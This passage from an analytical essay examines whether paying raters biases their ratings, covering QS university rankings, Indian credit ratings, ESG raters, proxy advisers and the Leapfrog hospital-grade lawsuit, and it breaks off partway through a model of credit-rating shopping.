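The easiest of these checks is to compare a client's scores with those from a second rater. This can rule out real improvement and most kinds of self-selection as explanations for a higher score. It cannot show whether the first rater favoured the client, coached it or helped with its reporting, because any of these can raise a client's score with one rater and leave it unchanged with another. Telling them apart requires seeing what the client submitted and how the rater treated it, and few raters let outsiders see either.

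### University rankings and Russian procurement records

Quacquarelli Symonds, or QS, began in 1990 by connecting university admissions offices with prospective students abroad, and now publishes the QS World University Rankings. Its revenue was roughly $51.5 million in 2019. It sells universities advertising, analytics, consulting and places at events. It also sells them an assessment called QS Stars. A university pays an audit fee, then an annual fee to use the stars in its promotion. QS shows the stars in its ranking tables.

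QS does not disclose which universities buy its services, but Russian universities have to publish their large procurement contracts. Chirikov matched those records from 2013 to June 2020 with the results of the 28 Russian universities in the 2021 QS ranking. Of these, 22 had bought QS-related services, in 94 contracts worth $2.86 million. Some of that money paid for travel and hotels, so Chirikov counted contracts instead of adding up their value, and called a university a frequent client if it had five or more.

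These universities had an unusually strong motive to rise in the rankings. A government programme that began in 2013 gave 21 Russian universities extra money, up to a fifth of their annual budgets, to get five of them into the world's top 100. Officials reviewed the universities' positions in the global rankings every year before deciding the next year's funding.

Between 2016 and 2021, frequent clients rose by an average of 191 places in the QS ranking and the other universities by 74. By itself this gap of 117 places could mean that better or more ambitious universities buy more consulting. Chirikov therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. In its usual form, the method takes the change in a group that some event affected and subtracts the change in a group that it did not affect. Chirikov compared the gap between the two groups in QS with the gap in a second ranking, published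 by Times Higher Education (THE), with which Russian universities had few contracts:

effect = (QS gain of frequent clients − QS gain of the others) − (THE gain of frequent clients − THE gain of the others)

The THE ranking showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. If frequent clients had really been improving faster, they should have risen more than the others in THE too, and the second bracket would have cancelled much of the first. The estimated effect is 0.75 standard deviations, or about 140 places. This is larger than the raw gap of 117, presumably because frequent clients did slightly worse than the others in THE.

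Chirikov then repeated the exercise for the staff-student ratio, which made up 20 per cent of the QS score. This time he compared the QS ratio with two others, the one in THE's data and the one that universities reported to the Russian ministry of higher education.

| Outcome in QS | Yardstick | Effect (standard deviations) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall position | THE ranking | 0.75 | 0.08 to 1.42 |
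| Staff-student ratio | THE data | 0.96 | −0.11 to 2.02 |
| Staff-student ratio | Ministry statistics | 0.94 | −0.16 to 2.04 |

Frequent clients gained about 14 points on the QS ratio score, while the others gained nothing. The ratio has a weight of 20 per cent, so 14 points add 2.8 points to a university's total. In the ministry's statistics the two groups changed by similar amounts, so the frequent clients were probably not hiring much faster. However, both intervals for the ratio include zero, so this part of the evidence is suggestive at best.

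Chirikov concludes that QS may have been more willing to accept inflated staff numbers from frequent clients. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Chirikov considers whether a hidden trait, such as a style of leadership, led universities both to buy from QS and to inflate their figures, and answers that such universities would also have inflated the figures they sent to THE. That is a good answer for universities that exaggerate everywhere, but it is less convincing for a university that decided to concentrate on QS, put its best staff on the QS forms and bought QS consulting as part of the same plan. A client may also have learned from QS's consultants how QS counts staff, which would have been of little use with THE.

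Advertising could also have raised a client's overall position through the survey of academics, which supplied 40 per cent of the QS score. QS invited universities to nominate people to take part, and some of the contracts paid for advertising on the QS website and sponsorship of QS events. If the people who saw the advertisements also answered the survey, a client's reputation could have risen in QS and not in THE, whose survey is separate, without anyone at QS favouring the client. The contracts and the rankings also cover overlapping years, so the rise may have come first, and a university already climbing in QS may have bought advertising to celebrate.

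The sample has only 28 universities, and fewer than ten of them, roughly the top quarter, were frequent clients. The confidence interval for the effect on overall position runs from about 15 places to about 265. Statistically significant effects in small studies also tend to be overestimates, so the true figure is probably below 140. Chirikov found that the result held after moving the cut-off for a frequent client by two contracts in either direction, and after leaving out the eight universities that had no QS rank in 2016. Those checks make it less likely that a single choice in the analysis produced the finding, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the small sample.

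According to Chirikov, university rankers respond to such suspicions by saying that internal procedures keep consulting and advertising from influencing the results. Most also point to external audits and advisory boards. QS could rebut the study more directly by publishing how often it rejects or corrects the staff numbers of clients and non-clients. It could also argue that its clients had learned to fill in the forms correctly. That explanation would clear QS of favouritism, but it would also mean that universities could improve their position by paying the company that ranks them.

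Chirikov told The PIE News, an international education news outlet, that the study was the first empirical evidence that rankers' conflicts of interest may harm ranking outcomes. A related study from the same year, *Do ads influence rankings?* (Jacqmin, 2021), examined universities that advertised in *Times Higher Education*, the magazine that published the THE ranking. Jacqmin compared each university with itself in other years, which removes any fixed difference between universities that advertise and those that do not. Advertising was associated with a rise of around 15 places in the next ranking. According to IREG Observatory, an association concerned with academic rankings, the link was stronger for some parts of the ranking, including teaching.

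Jacqmin found only mixed evidence that THE favoured its advertisers, and suggests that universities which advertise may also report their data better. A university that sets up an office to improve its image might well do both. The finding is still a problem for Chirikov's design, which uses THE as the neutral benchmark. But since Russian universities bought little from THE, a link between advertising and THE ranks would not have distorted the comparison much.

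Neither study establishes how much universities can shape the numbers they send. Hladchenko, in *Ukrainian universities in QS World University Rankings* (2025), examined six universities in the 2025 edition and found that the staff numbers on the QS website did not match the number of authors who gave those universities as their affiliation. A mismatch can be innocent, because many lecturers publish nothing and some authors are not staff. But a higher staff count raises a university's score for staff-student ratio and lowers its score for citations per member of staff, so a ranker needs firm rules about whom to count.

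Hladchenko did not study who bought services from QS, so the article is not evidence that clients did better. It does show that universities can work out for themselves how to respond to an indicator. After QS introduced an indicator that rewards working with researchers in many countries, Sumy State University began to give its academics points for articles that added a new country to the university's list. A client's score on such an indicator may therefore rise without any help from the ranker's consultants.

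### Credit ratings and later defaults in India

In 2010 India's securities regulator ordered credit rating agencies to disclose how much each issuer paid them for services other than ratings, as a share of its total payments. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to study 7,083 firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 473 of the firms ever bought such services, but non-rating business was important to the agencies. At CRISIL, the largest of them, ratings brought in 36 per cent of revenue in the 2013 financial year.

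After an adjustment for industry, firms that bought other services had ratings about three notches higher than firms that did not. Most of this difference is self-selection, because large, profitable firms buy more consulting and are also safer borrowers. About 31 per cent of the observations with the top rating, AAA, involved such a purchase, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those below BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating and the lowest that many investors will buy.

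To remove the self-selection, Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same firm in the same year. When one agency sells a firm consulting and another only rates it, both are rating a firm of the same quality. They also adjusted for some agencies being stricter than others in a given year. The gap fell from three notches to 0.3. This comparison depends on firms with more than one rater, which supply about a fifth of the observations. Banks and other financial firms account for 40 per cent of the purchases, and excluding them reduces the gap to between 0.15 and 0.25 of a notch.

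The effect may be larger than the average of 0.3 notches where a notch matters more. Indian rules restrict some insurers to bonds rated AA− or higher and mutual funds to bonds rated BBB− or higher. Among firms that an unpaid agency had rated just below one of those thresholds, and on which the agencies disagreed, the agency that sold consulting gave a rating about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this figure, because they chose the firms partly by the ratings they were trying to explain.

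Ratings were also higher where the firm paid more. The paper puts the effect of doubling the fee at about 0.4 of a notch, which seems too high. The 0.4 estimate is the effect of a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of one plus the payment in millions of rupees. If the median client doubled its payment from 0.52 to 1.04 million rupees, this logarithm would rise by 0.29, or about 0.12 of a notch in the rating.

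The evidence so far does not rule out the possibility that the higher rating is accurate and the unpaid agencies are too harsh. An agency that has worked inside a firm may know good things about it that other agencies do not, or its advice may have made the firm safer in ways the others have not yet noticed.

Default rates can test whether the paid agency's higher ratings for its clients are accurate. If they are, clients rated BBB should default about as often as other firms rated BBB. Clients should default less often if they have hidden strengths that even their higher ratings don't fully capture, and more often if their ratings are inflated, because some of those rated BBB would really belong in BB.

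In the sample, about 2.3 per cent of BBB observations and 5.4 per cent of BB observations were followed by a default within the next year. If one in five of the clients rated BBB really belonged in BB, the default rate among those clients would be about 2.9 per cent (0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 5.4) instead of 2.3.

Baghai and Becker found that clients defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating, by about one percentage point a year against an average default rate of 3.8 per cent. Among investment-grade firms, the difference was about 0.7 points against an average of 1.3 per cent. This is strong evidence against the idea that clients were simply better firms or that consulting had made them safer, since in either case they would have defaulted no more often than other firms with the same rating.

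The default test is less tightly controlled than the comparison of ratings. Whether a firm defaults doesn't depend on which agency rated it, so the test has to compare clients with other firms, and the two groups may have differed in some way that every agency missed. About two thirds of the observations with purchases were rated AAA or AA, where no firm defaulted, so the evidence comes from the other third. The estimated difference below investment grade is 12 percentage points, but fewer than 50 observations in that range involved a purchase.

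Baghai and Becker acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether agencies favoured their clients or clients used the consulting to learn to fool the agencies' models. They regard blame as a distraction from the quality of the ratings. An investor might agree, since a bad rating costs the same either way, but a regulator would need to know which happened to choose a remedy. Agencies in India already supplied the consulting through separate subsidiaries, which did not prevent the gap in ratings.

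Rating assessments make it easy for an agency to favour and coach the borrowers it rates. In a rating assessment, a borrower pays an agency to say how a planned merger or share repurchase would affect its rating. The borrower learns how the agency decides ratings, and the agency may find it awkward to give a lower rating later. Fitch, one of the three largest agencies, began to offer the service in 2002, a year after its chief executive said that the firm had looked at it and "saw the potential conflicts".

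### ESG ratings after Moody's and S&P bought the raters

ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and their main buyers are investors. In 2019 Moody's, one of the big credit rating agencies, took over the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P, another, bought RobecoSAM's ESG rating business. Companies that had long paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings were now important customers of the firms that owned their ESG raters.

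*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) used these takeovers as a test. It compared the ESG ratings of the new owners' credit clients with those of other companies, before and after the takeovers, and measured each rating against the ratings of three other agencies. This difference-in-differences study covered more than 25,000 ratings, a much bigger sample than the Russian one. Clients' ratings rose by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation relative to non-clients'. If ratings are normally distributed, that would move a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

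The design deals with self-selection better than the university studies do, because the rated companies did not choose the takeovers. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, reports that the ratings of clients and non-clients had not been diverging beforehand, and that the rise was about twice as large for the closest third of clients (0.214 on the study's scale) as for the most distant third (0.108). Coaching is a less likely explanation here than in Russia or India, because the clients paid for credit ratings, not ESG advice.

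Li and colleagues found that the ESG ratings became worse at predicting news about the companies' conduct under the new owners. The ratings should have become better at this if the owners had passed on useful private information about their clients. Mirova adds that higher ratings were associated with higher greenhouse gas emissions later on. Like the defaults in India, these results are evidence against the private-information explanation, but they are weaker evidence because people disagree about what an ESG rating should predict.

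Both sides seem to have gained. Clients with inflated ratings issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the agencies kept more of their credit rating business. The bias was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG record, perhaps because outsiders could have spotted an inflated rating more easily. Li and colleagues have no direct evidence of what happened inside the agencies. They think the owners may have given explicit instructions, or staff may just have got into the habit of pleasing clients. Moody's has since left the ESG ratings business. Responsible Investor reported that the company would close its ESG unit and offer clients ratings from MSCI, one of the three agencies the study used as a benchmark.

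A related study, *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, looked at ownership instead of payments. It found that companies which share an owner with an ESG rater get higher ratings from that rater, while other agencies' ratings of them do not change. Part of the difference arose because the common owner passed on favourable but unimportant information. This falls somewhere between favouritism and help with reporting, since the rater may have honestly scored the information it received, but the owner made sure it received good news. Companies with high initial ratings later performed worse.

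These effects are much smaller than the Russian one. Ratings in the Indian sample have a standard deviation of 3.8 notches, so 0.3 of a notch is about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for ESG and 0.75 for QS. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because Chirikov measured changes in position over five years and because QS may well have more discretion over staff counts than a bond rater has over a balance sheet. Still, the larger studies are a better basis for estimating the effect of consulting at an unstudied rater, and they suggest a modest bias.

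### Advisers on shareholder votes

Proxy advisers tell investment funds how to vote at companies' annual meetings, for example on executive pay. They are raters of a sort, since a recommendation to vote against the board amounts to a poor rating. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), sells companies governance advice through a subsidiary, ISS-Corporate. A company can therefore buy help with a pay plan from one part of the group while another part advises shareholders on whether to approve it.

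*Outsourcing Corporate Governance* found that the entry of a competitor, Glass Lewis, reduced ISS's favouritism towards management for most types of proposal. The study also checked that this result did not come from how Glass Lewis chose which companies to cover. If ISS had sided with managers simply because they were usually right, competition would have given it no reason to side with them less.

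The result is indirect evidence about consulting, because it compares companies by whether the newcomer covered them, not by whether they bought advice. ISS might have leaned towards management for other reasons, such as a wish to avoid arguments, and taken more care once investors had an alternative.

ISS-Corporate says in its press releases that the research teams are separate from it and give no company preferential treatment, whether or not the company has bought ISS-Corporate's services. According to Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 told the Securities and Exchange Commission to review its rules on proxy advisers and mentioned conflicts of interest, although the order also rebuked the advisers for supporting ESG and diversity policies. Some customers have reduced their dependence on the advisers. For example, Wells Fargo's wealth and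 investment business introduced its own voting system in January 2026.

### How to test a rater

Someone with a spreadsheet can run a rough version of these studies in a few weeks on almost any rater with some identifiable clients.

1. List the clients, with the date of each one's first purchase. Procurement portals are the best source. Event sponsorships, case studies on the rater's website and clients' own press releases will add some names, though they over-represent clients who are pleased with the result.
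2. Find a second rater that measures much the same thing and sells little or nothing to the rated organisations. Official statistics on one component of the rating will also do.
3. Plot both ratings for clients and non-clients over several years before the first purchases. If the clients were already pulling ahead, a later gap says little about the payments.
4. Calculate the difference in differences. Suppose clients gained 12 points with the rater and 5 with the second rater, while non-clients gained 6 and 4. The estimate is (12 − 6) − (5 − 4), or 5 points.
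5. Break the gain down by component. If it comes from figures that the organisations supply themselves, or from staff judgement, then favour, coaching and help with reporting are all possible. If it comes from public data to which the rater applies a fixed formula, favour towards a single client is unlikely.
6. Compare clients and non-clients that hold the same grade on some later outcome, such as defaults, deaths or regulators' fines. If the clients do worse, the rater has probably graded them too generously.
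7. Ask the rater to let an outsider rescore a sample of client and non-client submissions with the names removed. If the blind scores for clients come out lower than the published ones, and those for non-clients do not, the rater has favoured its clients. If the scores match, look next at whether the submitted figures agree with official records.

Before running the test, a rater should check whether the sample is large enough to detect a bias. With 28 organisations, seven of them clients, the test will reliably detect only a bias of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any of the effects described above. It needs about 175 clients and 175 non-clients to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. Many raters have fewer clients than that, and for them the blind rescoring in step 7 is likely to be more informative than the statistical test.

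## Depending on rated organisations for data: the Leapfrog case

A rater that grades hospitals using information only they hold must find a way to keep them supplying it. In March 2026 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Leapfrog Group had broken the law by giving very low marks to hospitals that did not fill in its survey. The trial revealed internal emails and prices of a kind that raters seldom publish.

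### Leniency and penalties

A hospital will normally answer a rater's survey if

value of its grade if it answers − cost of answering > value of its grade if it does not

Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, testified that the survey takes two weeks of staff time. A rater that wants more hospitals to respond can shorten its survey, but then it learns less. It can also give more lenient grades to hospitals that respond, or mark down those that don't.

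Leniency makes participating hospitals look better than they are, and a penalty for not participating makes the others look worse. Both therefore favour the participant when a reader compares a hospital that answered with one that did not.

A rater can threaten to penalise an organisation for not cooperating only if it can publish a grade without the organisation's help. Leapfrog can do this because it can use Medicare data instead, and a rater of AI developers can do it by working from public documents. A rater that needs the organisation's permission for any access has little to offer in return except lenient grading.

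Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rater is lenient. In spring 2025, no hospital that took part in Leapfrog's survey got an F. Leniency could explain that result, but so could safer hospitals being more willing to take part.

### How Leapfrog graded hospitals that did not answer

Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, all part of the Tenet Healthcare chain, sued Leapfrog on 30 April 2025. They had stopped answering its survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. Judge Donald Middlebrooks heard the case without a jury and signed his order on 6 March 2026. The full order is in the *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026) that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, issued when Leapfrog appealed.

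Leapfrog calculates its grade from 22 measures. Half the grade comes from ten measures of outcomes, such as infections and falls, and half from twelve measures of a hospital's structures and processes, such as whether doctors order medicines by computer.

If a hospital does not answer the survey, Leapfrog can still use Medicare data for the ten outcomes and for five of the twelve process measures. The survey is the only source for the other seven. Leapfrog drops three of these, which cover leadership, feedback and the nursing workforce, and spreads their weight over the other process measures. It imputes scores for the remaining four: computerised ordering of medicines, bar-code checks when staff give medicines, doctors' staffing of intensive care, and hand hygiene.

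| Process measures | Weight if the hospital answers | Weight if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Five from Medicare data | 15% | 19% |
| Four that Leapfrog imputes | 24% | 31% |
| Three that Leapfrog drops | 11% | 0 |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

Before fall 2024, if a hospital did not report data and had no recent score, Leapfrog gave it the average score of similar hospitals on three of the four measures for which it filled in missing scores. On the fourth, intensive care staffing, Leapfrog gave it the lowest level, "Limited Achievement". From fall 2024 Leapfrog gave such hospitals the lowest level on all four. It also reduced how long a hospital's last real score counted, from four or five rounds of grades, depending on the measure, to two rounds, or about a year.

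Leapfrog assigned scores of 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100 to hospitals that did not participate, for a total of 60 out of 400. Participating hospitals averaged 362 in spring 2025. Leapfrog set each value at the lowest score of any participant on that measure, but no participant had the lowest score on all four, so every participant had a higher total than the hospitals that did not participate.

The change applied equally to every hospital that did not submit data, and Leapfrog included it in its published method. Any bias was in the design of the rating and did not require anyone to tamper with individual scores.

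### Why Leapfrog made the change

Leapfrog reasonably complained that, under the old rule, a hospital with poor hand hygiene could skip the survey and get average marks for it. Middlebrooks accepted that the problem was understandable, but he concluded from the emails that Leapfrog had designed the new rule as a punishment.

Binder had written that the lowest score would matter a great deal to hospitals and give them "a major incentive" to take part. Patrick Romano, on the grade's expert panel since 2011, called the plan a "backdoor approach" and wrote to Leapfrog that if it wanted to penalise hospitals for not taking part, it should do so "in a clear and unmistakable manner". A panel member replied "It's just business, folks!" when a colleague at a non-participating hospital described the change as blackmail.

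Some of the messages are less damaging. Alex Campione, the programme manager, agreed in a message to a colleague that low scores would be drastic, but added that at some point Leapfrog had to assume that hospitals that did not report were probably performing poorly. So at least some staff seem to have believed that the low scores were closer to the truth. Campione nevertheless testified that the assigned values were "mathematically arbitrary".

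Leapfrog told the public that its outside expert panel guided its method. The panel debated how to treat missing data, but neither the panel nor the board voted on the change, and Leapfrog did not ask whether the panel approved. Anyone relying on a rater's expert panel should therefore check whether the panel can block a change or only comment on it.

Participation rose from 64 per cent in 2023 to 73 per cent before the change and 79 per cent after it. Middlebrooks took the increase as evidence that the penalty had worked. It probably did bring some hospitals in, but on his figures, nine of the fifteen percentage points came before the change. Some hospitals may have acted early, since Leapfrog had asked for comments on its plan, but participation could also have been rising for other reasons.

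The trial order in the Eleventh Circuit file also describes how Leapfrog earns money from the answers. Insurers and others license its data, and in 2022 they signed contracts worth between $7,500 and $252,607. An internal document recommended increasing participation so that buyers would see the data as the most complete available, which would help Leapfrog defend its prices. Middlebrooks inferred that Leapfrog had sacrificed the accuracy of its grades to "the goal to maximize revenue", though he did not object to the sale of data as such.

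Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a more specific allegation about money when he sued Leapfrog and Binder in a state court on 20 November 2026. According to *Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals* (2026), on the local site BocaNewsNow, he alleges that Binder approved the change herself about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog was heading for a shortfall of roughly $540,000. The complaint puts sales of badge licences at more than $4 million in the 2025 financial year, at $6,700 to $29,900 each, which is well above the 2017 prices. At those prices, roughly 20 to 80 extra licences would have covered the shortfall. Hospitals that answer the survey are much more likely to get an A, so a financial motive is plausible. But no court has tested these allegations, and the timing could be a coincidence.

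Binder wrote at the time that Leapfrog wanted more hospitals to participate, which is strong evidence that it did. The evidence that it wanted them for the revenue is weaker, since a rater with no data to sell would also want more hospitals to respond so that its ratings would be more complete. Data sales add to the temptation to penalise hospitals that don't respond, but some of that temptation would remain if the sales stopped.

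### Whether the change lowered the hospitals' grades

The two sides' experts disagreed about whether the penalty made a difference. Mark Rule, a consultant who testified for Leapfrog, removed the four imputed scores, spread their weight over the measures for which Leapfrog had data, and found that the five hospitals' grades were still poor. Sean Nicholson, a health economist who testified for the hospitals, gave non-participating hospitals the average participant's score on all seven missing process measures and concluded that the penalty did make a difference.

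Rule and Nicholson were answering different questions, so both could be right. Rule's calculation shows how the hospitals did on what Leapfrog knew about them, while Nicholson's shows how they would have done if they had matched the average participant on everything else. Neither calculation can show how good the hospitals' hand hygiene was.

Middlebrooks said that the evidence did not settle the matter, though he leaned towards the hospitals. He pointed out that Leapfrog could not have graded them as Rule's calculation assumed, because its own rules prevent it from grading a hospital that lacks more than six measures, and without imputation these hospitals lacked seven. He also noted that all five hospitals' grades fell by at least one grade, from Cs and Ds in spring 2024 to two Ds and three Fs a year later. The decline is suggestive, but other things may have changed during the year. Even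 under the old rule, which was generous to hospitals that did not report data, none of the five had done better than a C.

The Leapfrog Group replies that more than 400 other hospitals declined to take part and still got better grades than these five in spring 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Middlebrooks's statement that the new rule made a passing grade "almost impossible". Some of the 400 may have avoided the penalty because they had answered recently enough for their old scores to count. But an internal Leapfrog email listed two hospitals that received the penalty and still got an A. The same email counted 902 participants with an A, so the penalty could still be very large even though it didn't rule out an A.

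Other evidence on the five hospitals is mixed. Stet News' *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) contrasted their win in court with their poor ratings from Medicare. But according to Florida's complaint, publicly reported outcomes at one of them, Delray Medical Center, were 16 per cent better than the national average.

Under Florida's consumer protection law, it was enough that Leapfrog had misled people about what the grades were based on, so Middlebrooks did not need to decide whether the grades were right.

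### Leapfrog's defence

Leapfrog says that its survey is free, that it sells no consulting and that licence fees cover its costs. These points help to answer the charge that hospitals can buy grades. The five hospitals had made that charge too, and their group, Palm Beach Health Network (2025), accused Leapfrog of rewarding only hospitals that "either pay or supply free data". But the ruling was mainly about the free data, and the lack of a submission fee does not help Leapfrog much on that point.

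Leapfrog also argues that it hid nothing. *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* calls Leapfrog the most transparent rating system in the country and warns that if its openness counts as deceptive, no rating is safe from the courts. Leapfrog did publish the new rule, but few patients would have found it. A marketing professor who testified for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote explaining that Leapfrog had assigned a score. About 3 per cent of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the 26-page document that sets out the method, which covers imputation on page 16. The website told readers that the grade reflected how well a hospital did on safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey".

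Publication let experts and hospitals discover the penalty, but patients mostly saw an F and a reassuring sentence. Middlebrooks seems right about this, whatever one thinks of the rest of his order.

The more difficult part of the defence is that a hospital's failure to respond may hide poor safety, a problem statisticians call non-response bias. The suspicion is reasonable, since American health plans that kept their results private had lower quality on average than those that allowed publication. Middlebrooks rejected it because neither Leapfrog nor its expert had analysed whether not responding predicted poor performance, and because the work involved was enough to explain why a hospital might not respond. He added that the five hospitals had scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures when they last responded, in 2021.

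He may have dismissed the idea too quickly. A hospital may be short of staff and also have something to hide, and scores from 2021 are weak evidence about 2024. But Leapfrog gave hospitals that did not submit data 60 points when the average was 362, so it needed to show that they were far worse than average.

Leapfrog could test the size of the bias with data it should already have. Many hospitals joined the survey as participation rose from 64 to 79 per cent, and their first answers show how hospitals that previously did not respond perform. An average of 340 points would mean the penalty was far too harsh, while an average of 150 would make it much easier to defend. The test would be imperfect because the worst hospitals may have stayed out and others may have improved before they joined.

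### The ruling and the appeal

Middlebrooks found that Leapfrog's practices were both unfair and deceptive. He ordered it to withdraw the five hospitals' grades from three rounds and to notify everyone who had paid to license those rounds. He also banned it from grading the five by any method that fills in missing survey data with assumed values, uses different weights for hospitals that do not answer, or otherwise marks a hospital down for not supplying data.

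The order covers only the five hospitals, but Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reported that Leapfrog would leave out every hospital affected by the imputation. When the spring 2026 grades came out in May, Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Leapfrog would no longer grade hospitals that do not take part in its surveys. About 450 hospitals went without a grade.

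Leapfrog's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is still pending. Leapfrog filed its opening brief on 10 September. The court's *Notice of Court Action* (2026) gave the hospitals until 13 November to respond and Leapfrog until 18 December to reply, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Despite its headline, WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) described a June ruling by the trial court, where Middlebrooks denied Leapfrog's request to change his judgment or hold a new trial.

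Leapfrog mainly argues that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment, according to Mayer (2026) in *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*. Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that large news organisations have supported it. The argument is stronger for some parts of the order than for others. How much weight to give hand hygiene is a matter of judgement, and so, arguably, is how to treat a hospital that refuses to answer, but whether a grade rests on actual performance data is a question of fact. The appeals court could in principle uphold the ruling on what Leapfrog told the public and still decide that a judge should not restrict how Leapfrog calculates a grade.

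### Options for missing data

A simplified example shows how much the treatment of missing data can matter. Suppose a hospital does not answer the survey. Its other measures average 70 out of 100 and carry 69 per cent of the weight, and the four missing measures carry 31 per cent. If the rater gives it an average of x on those four, its score is

0.69 × 70 + 0.31x = 48.3 + 0.31x

At Leapfrog's lowest levels, x is 15 (60 divided by 4), and the hospital scores about 53. At the participants' average, x is 90.5, and the hospital scores about 76. If the rater leaves out the four measures and uses only the others, the hospital scores 70.

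| Treatment of the four measures | Score | Who gains by not answering |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the lowest level | 53 | Almost nobody |
| Leave them out | 70 | Hospitals that would average under 70 on the four |
| Assign the participants' average | 76 | Hospitals that would average under 90.5 on the four |
| Refuse to grade | None | Hospitals that expect a bad grade |

A hospital's score can differ by 23 points depending on the rule, even when its known performance is the same, and that difference could easily be more than one letter grade.

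Assigning the lowest level gives hospitals the strongest reason to answer, but it is accurate only for a hospital that would score 15. It is a better guess than the participants' average of 90.5 if the hospital's true score on the four measures is below about 53, the midpoint between the two. Leapfrog's case for the change depended on hospitals that didn't answer having scores that low, or nearly that low.

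Leaving out the missing measures is the most natural choice for a rater that wants to report only what it knows. This assumes that the hospital does about as well on those measures as on the others, but it could do better or worse. It would also be a problem for Leapfrog because hospitals that don't respond would have too few measures for a grade, and because the court order forbids different weights for the five hospitals that sued.

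Refusing to grade avoids false precision, but it discards the 15 measures for which Leapfrog has data. It also lets a hospital that expects an F stop answering and avoid a grade, so a patient looking for the most dangerous hospital in the area may not find it on the list. If enough bad hospitals leave, the published grades will make hospitals in general look safer than they are. The rater will be under more pressure to be lenient, since any hospital it offends can leave.

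A better option would be to grade every hospital on the 15 measures that Leapfrog can get without the survey, and to publish the survey results separately. If a hospital declined to answer the survey, Leapfrog would say so next to its grade. The grade would be less complete, and fewer hospitals might answer, but hospitals could not avoid a grade by declining the survey. This approach also seems compatible with the order, because Leapfrog would treat participants and non-participants alike.

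A rater that wants to keep a single score can publish it as a range. In the example, the hospital would score 53 if it were at the lowest level on all four measures and 79 if it were perfect on them, so the rater could report "53 to 79, survey not answered". A range is honest, but harder to show on a website than a letter grade.

### Schools that stopped supplying data to U.S. News

Leapfrog could put pressure on hospitals partly because most of them are less well known than the grade. A rater can put less pressure on famous organisations. In November 2022 Yale Law School said it would stop giving data to U.S. News for its law school ranking. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of other law schools followed over the next few months. Harvard Medical School withdrew from the medical ranking in January 2023, and several other leading medical schools then did the same.

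U.S. News kept ranking the law schools, using figures they have to report to their accreditor, the American Bar Association. It did not punish the schools that had withdrawn. Two of them, Yale and Stanford, shared first place in the ranking published in May 2023. Ranking Yale near the bottom for not filling in a form would probably have damaged U.S. News more than Yale.

U.S. News also changed its formula, including by giving full credit for graduates on fellowships funded by their own law school, as Yale and others had wanted. This may have been an improvement, since many of those fellowships are in public interest law and the old rule discouraged schools from funding them. It may also have been a concession to get the schools back. U.S. News could keep publishing its ranking using public data, but it still had a reason to keep the best-known schools happy.

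## Choosing who pays: evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies earned most of their income from readers for about sixty years, and have since earned most of it from the borrowers they rate. Researchers can check the ratings against whether borrowers repay their debts or default. Credit ratings provide much more evidence than other ratings on whether it matters who pays, though researchers disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

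### Why the agencies switched

In 1909 John Moody sold subscribers a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) finds that public information largely explained the grades, so subscribers could have worked out much of the book themselves. Yet when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, its yield (the return investors demand) rose. So an agency could produce useful ratings without borrowers' money or inside information.

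Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites White's observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap copying, which is suggestive but doesn't show that copying caused it. Another common explanation is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made investors nervous about large borrowers, which gave those borrowers a reason to pay for ratings. Both explanations could be right, because the agencies needed someone new to charge and the issuers had to be willing to pay.

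In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to designate agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Both agencies had already switched by then, so the rule did not cause the change, but it sustained demand for ratings and kept out competitors. According to the Mercatus Center, the SEC designated only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers left just the original three by the end of 2000.

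In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum fee of $67,500 and discounts for frequent customers. At the top rate, a company issuing a $500 million bond would have paid $212,500.

### Inflation and shopping

The issuer-pays model can raise ratings in two ways. An agency may inflate a rating because it wants the issuer's business, publishing BBB when it believes BB is correct. Or all the agencies may be honest, and the bias may come from ratings shopping.

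Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model both in *The Credit Ratings Game*. An investment is either good and never defaults, or bad and defaults with probability p. The agency sets a fee, then receives a private signal about the investment that is correct with probability e. It shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency earns nothing by reporting bad news honestly.

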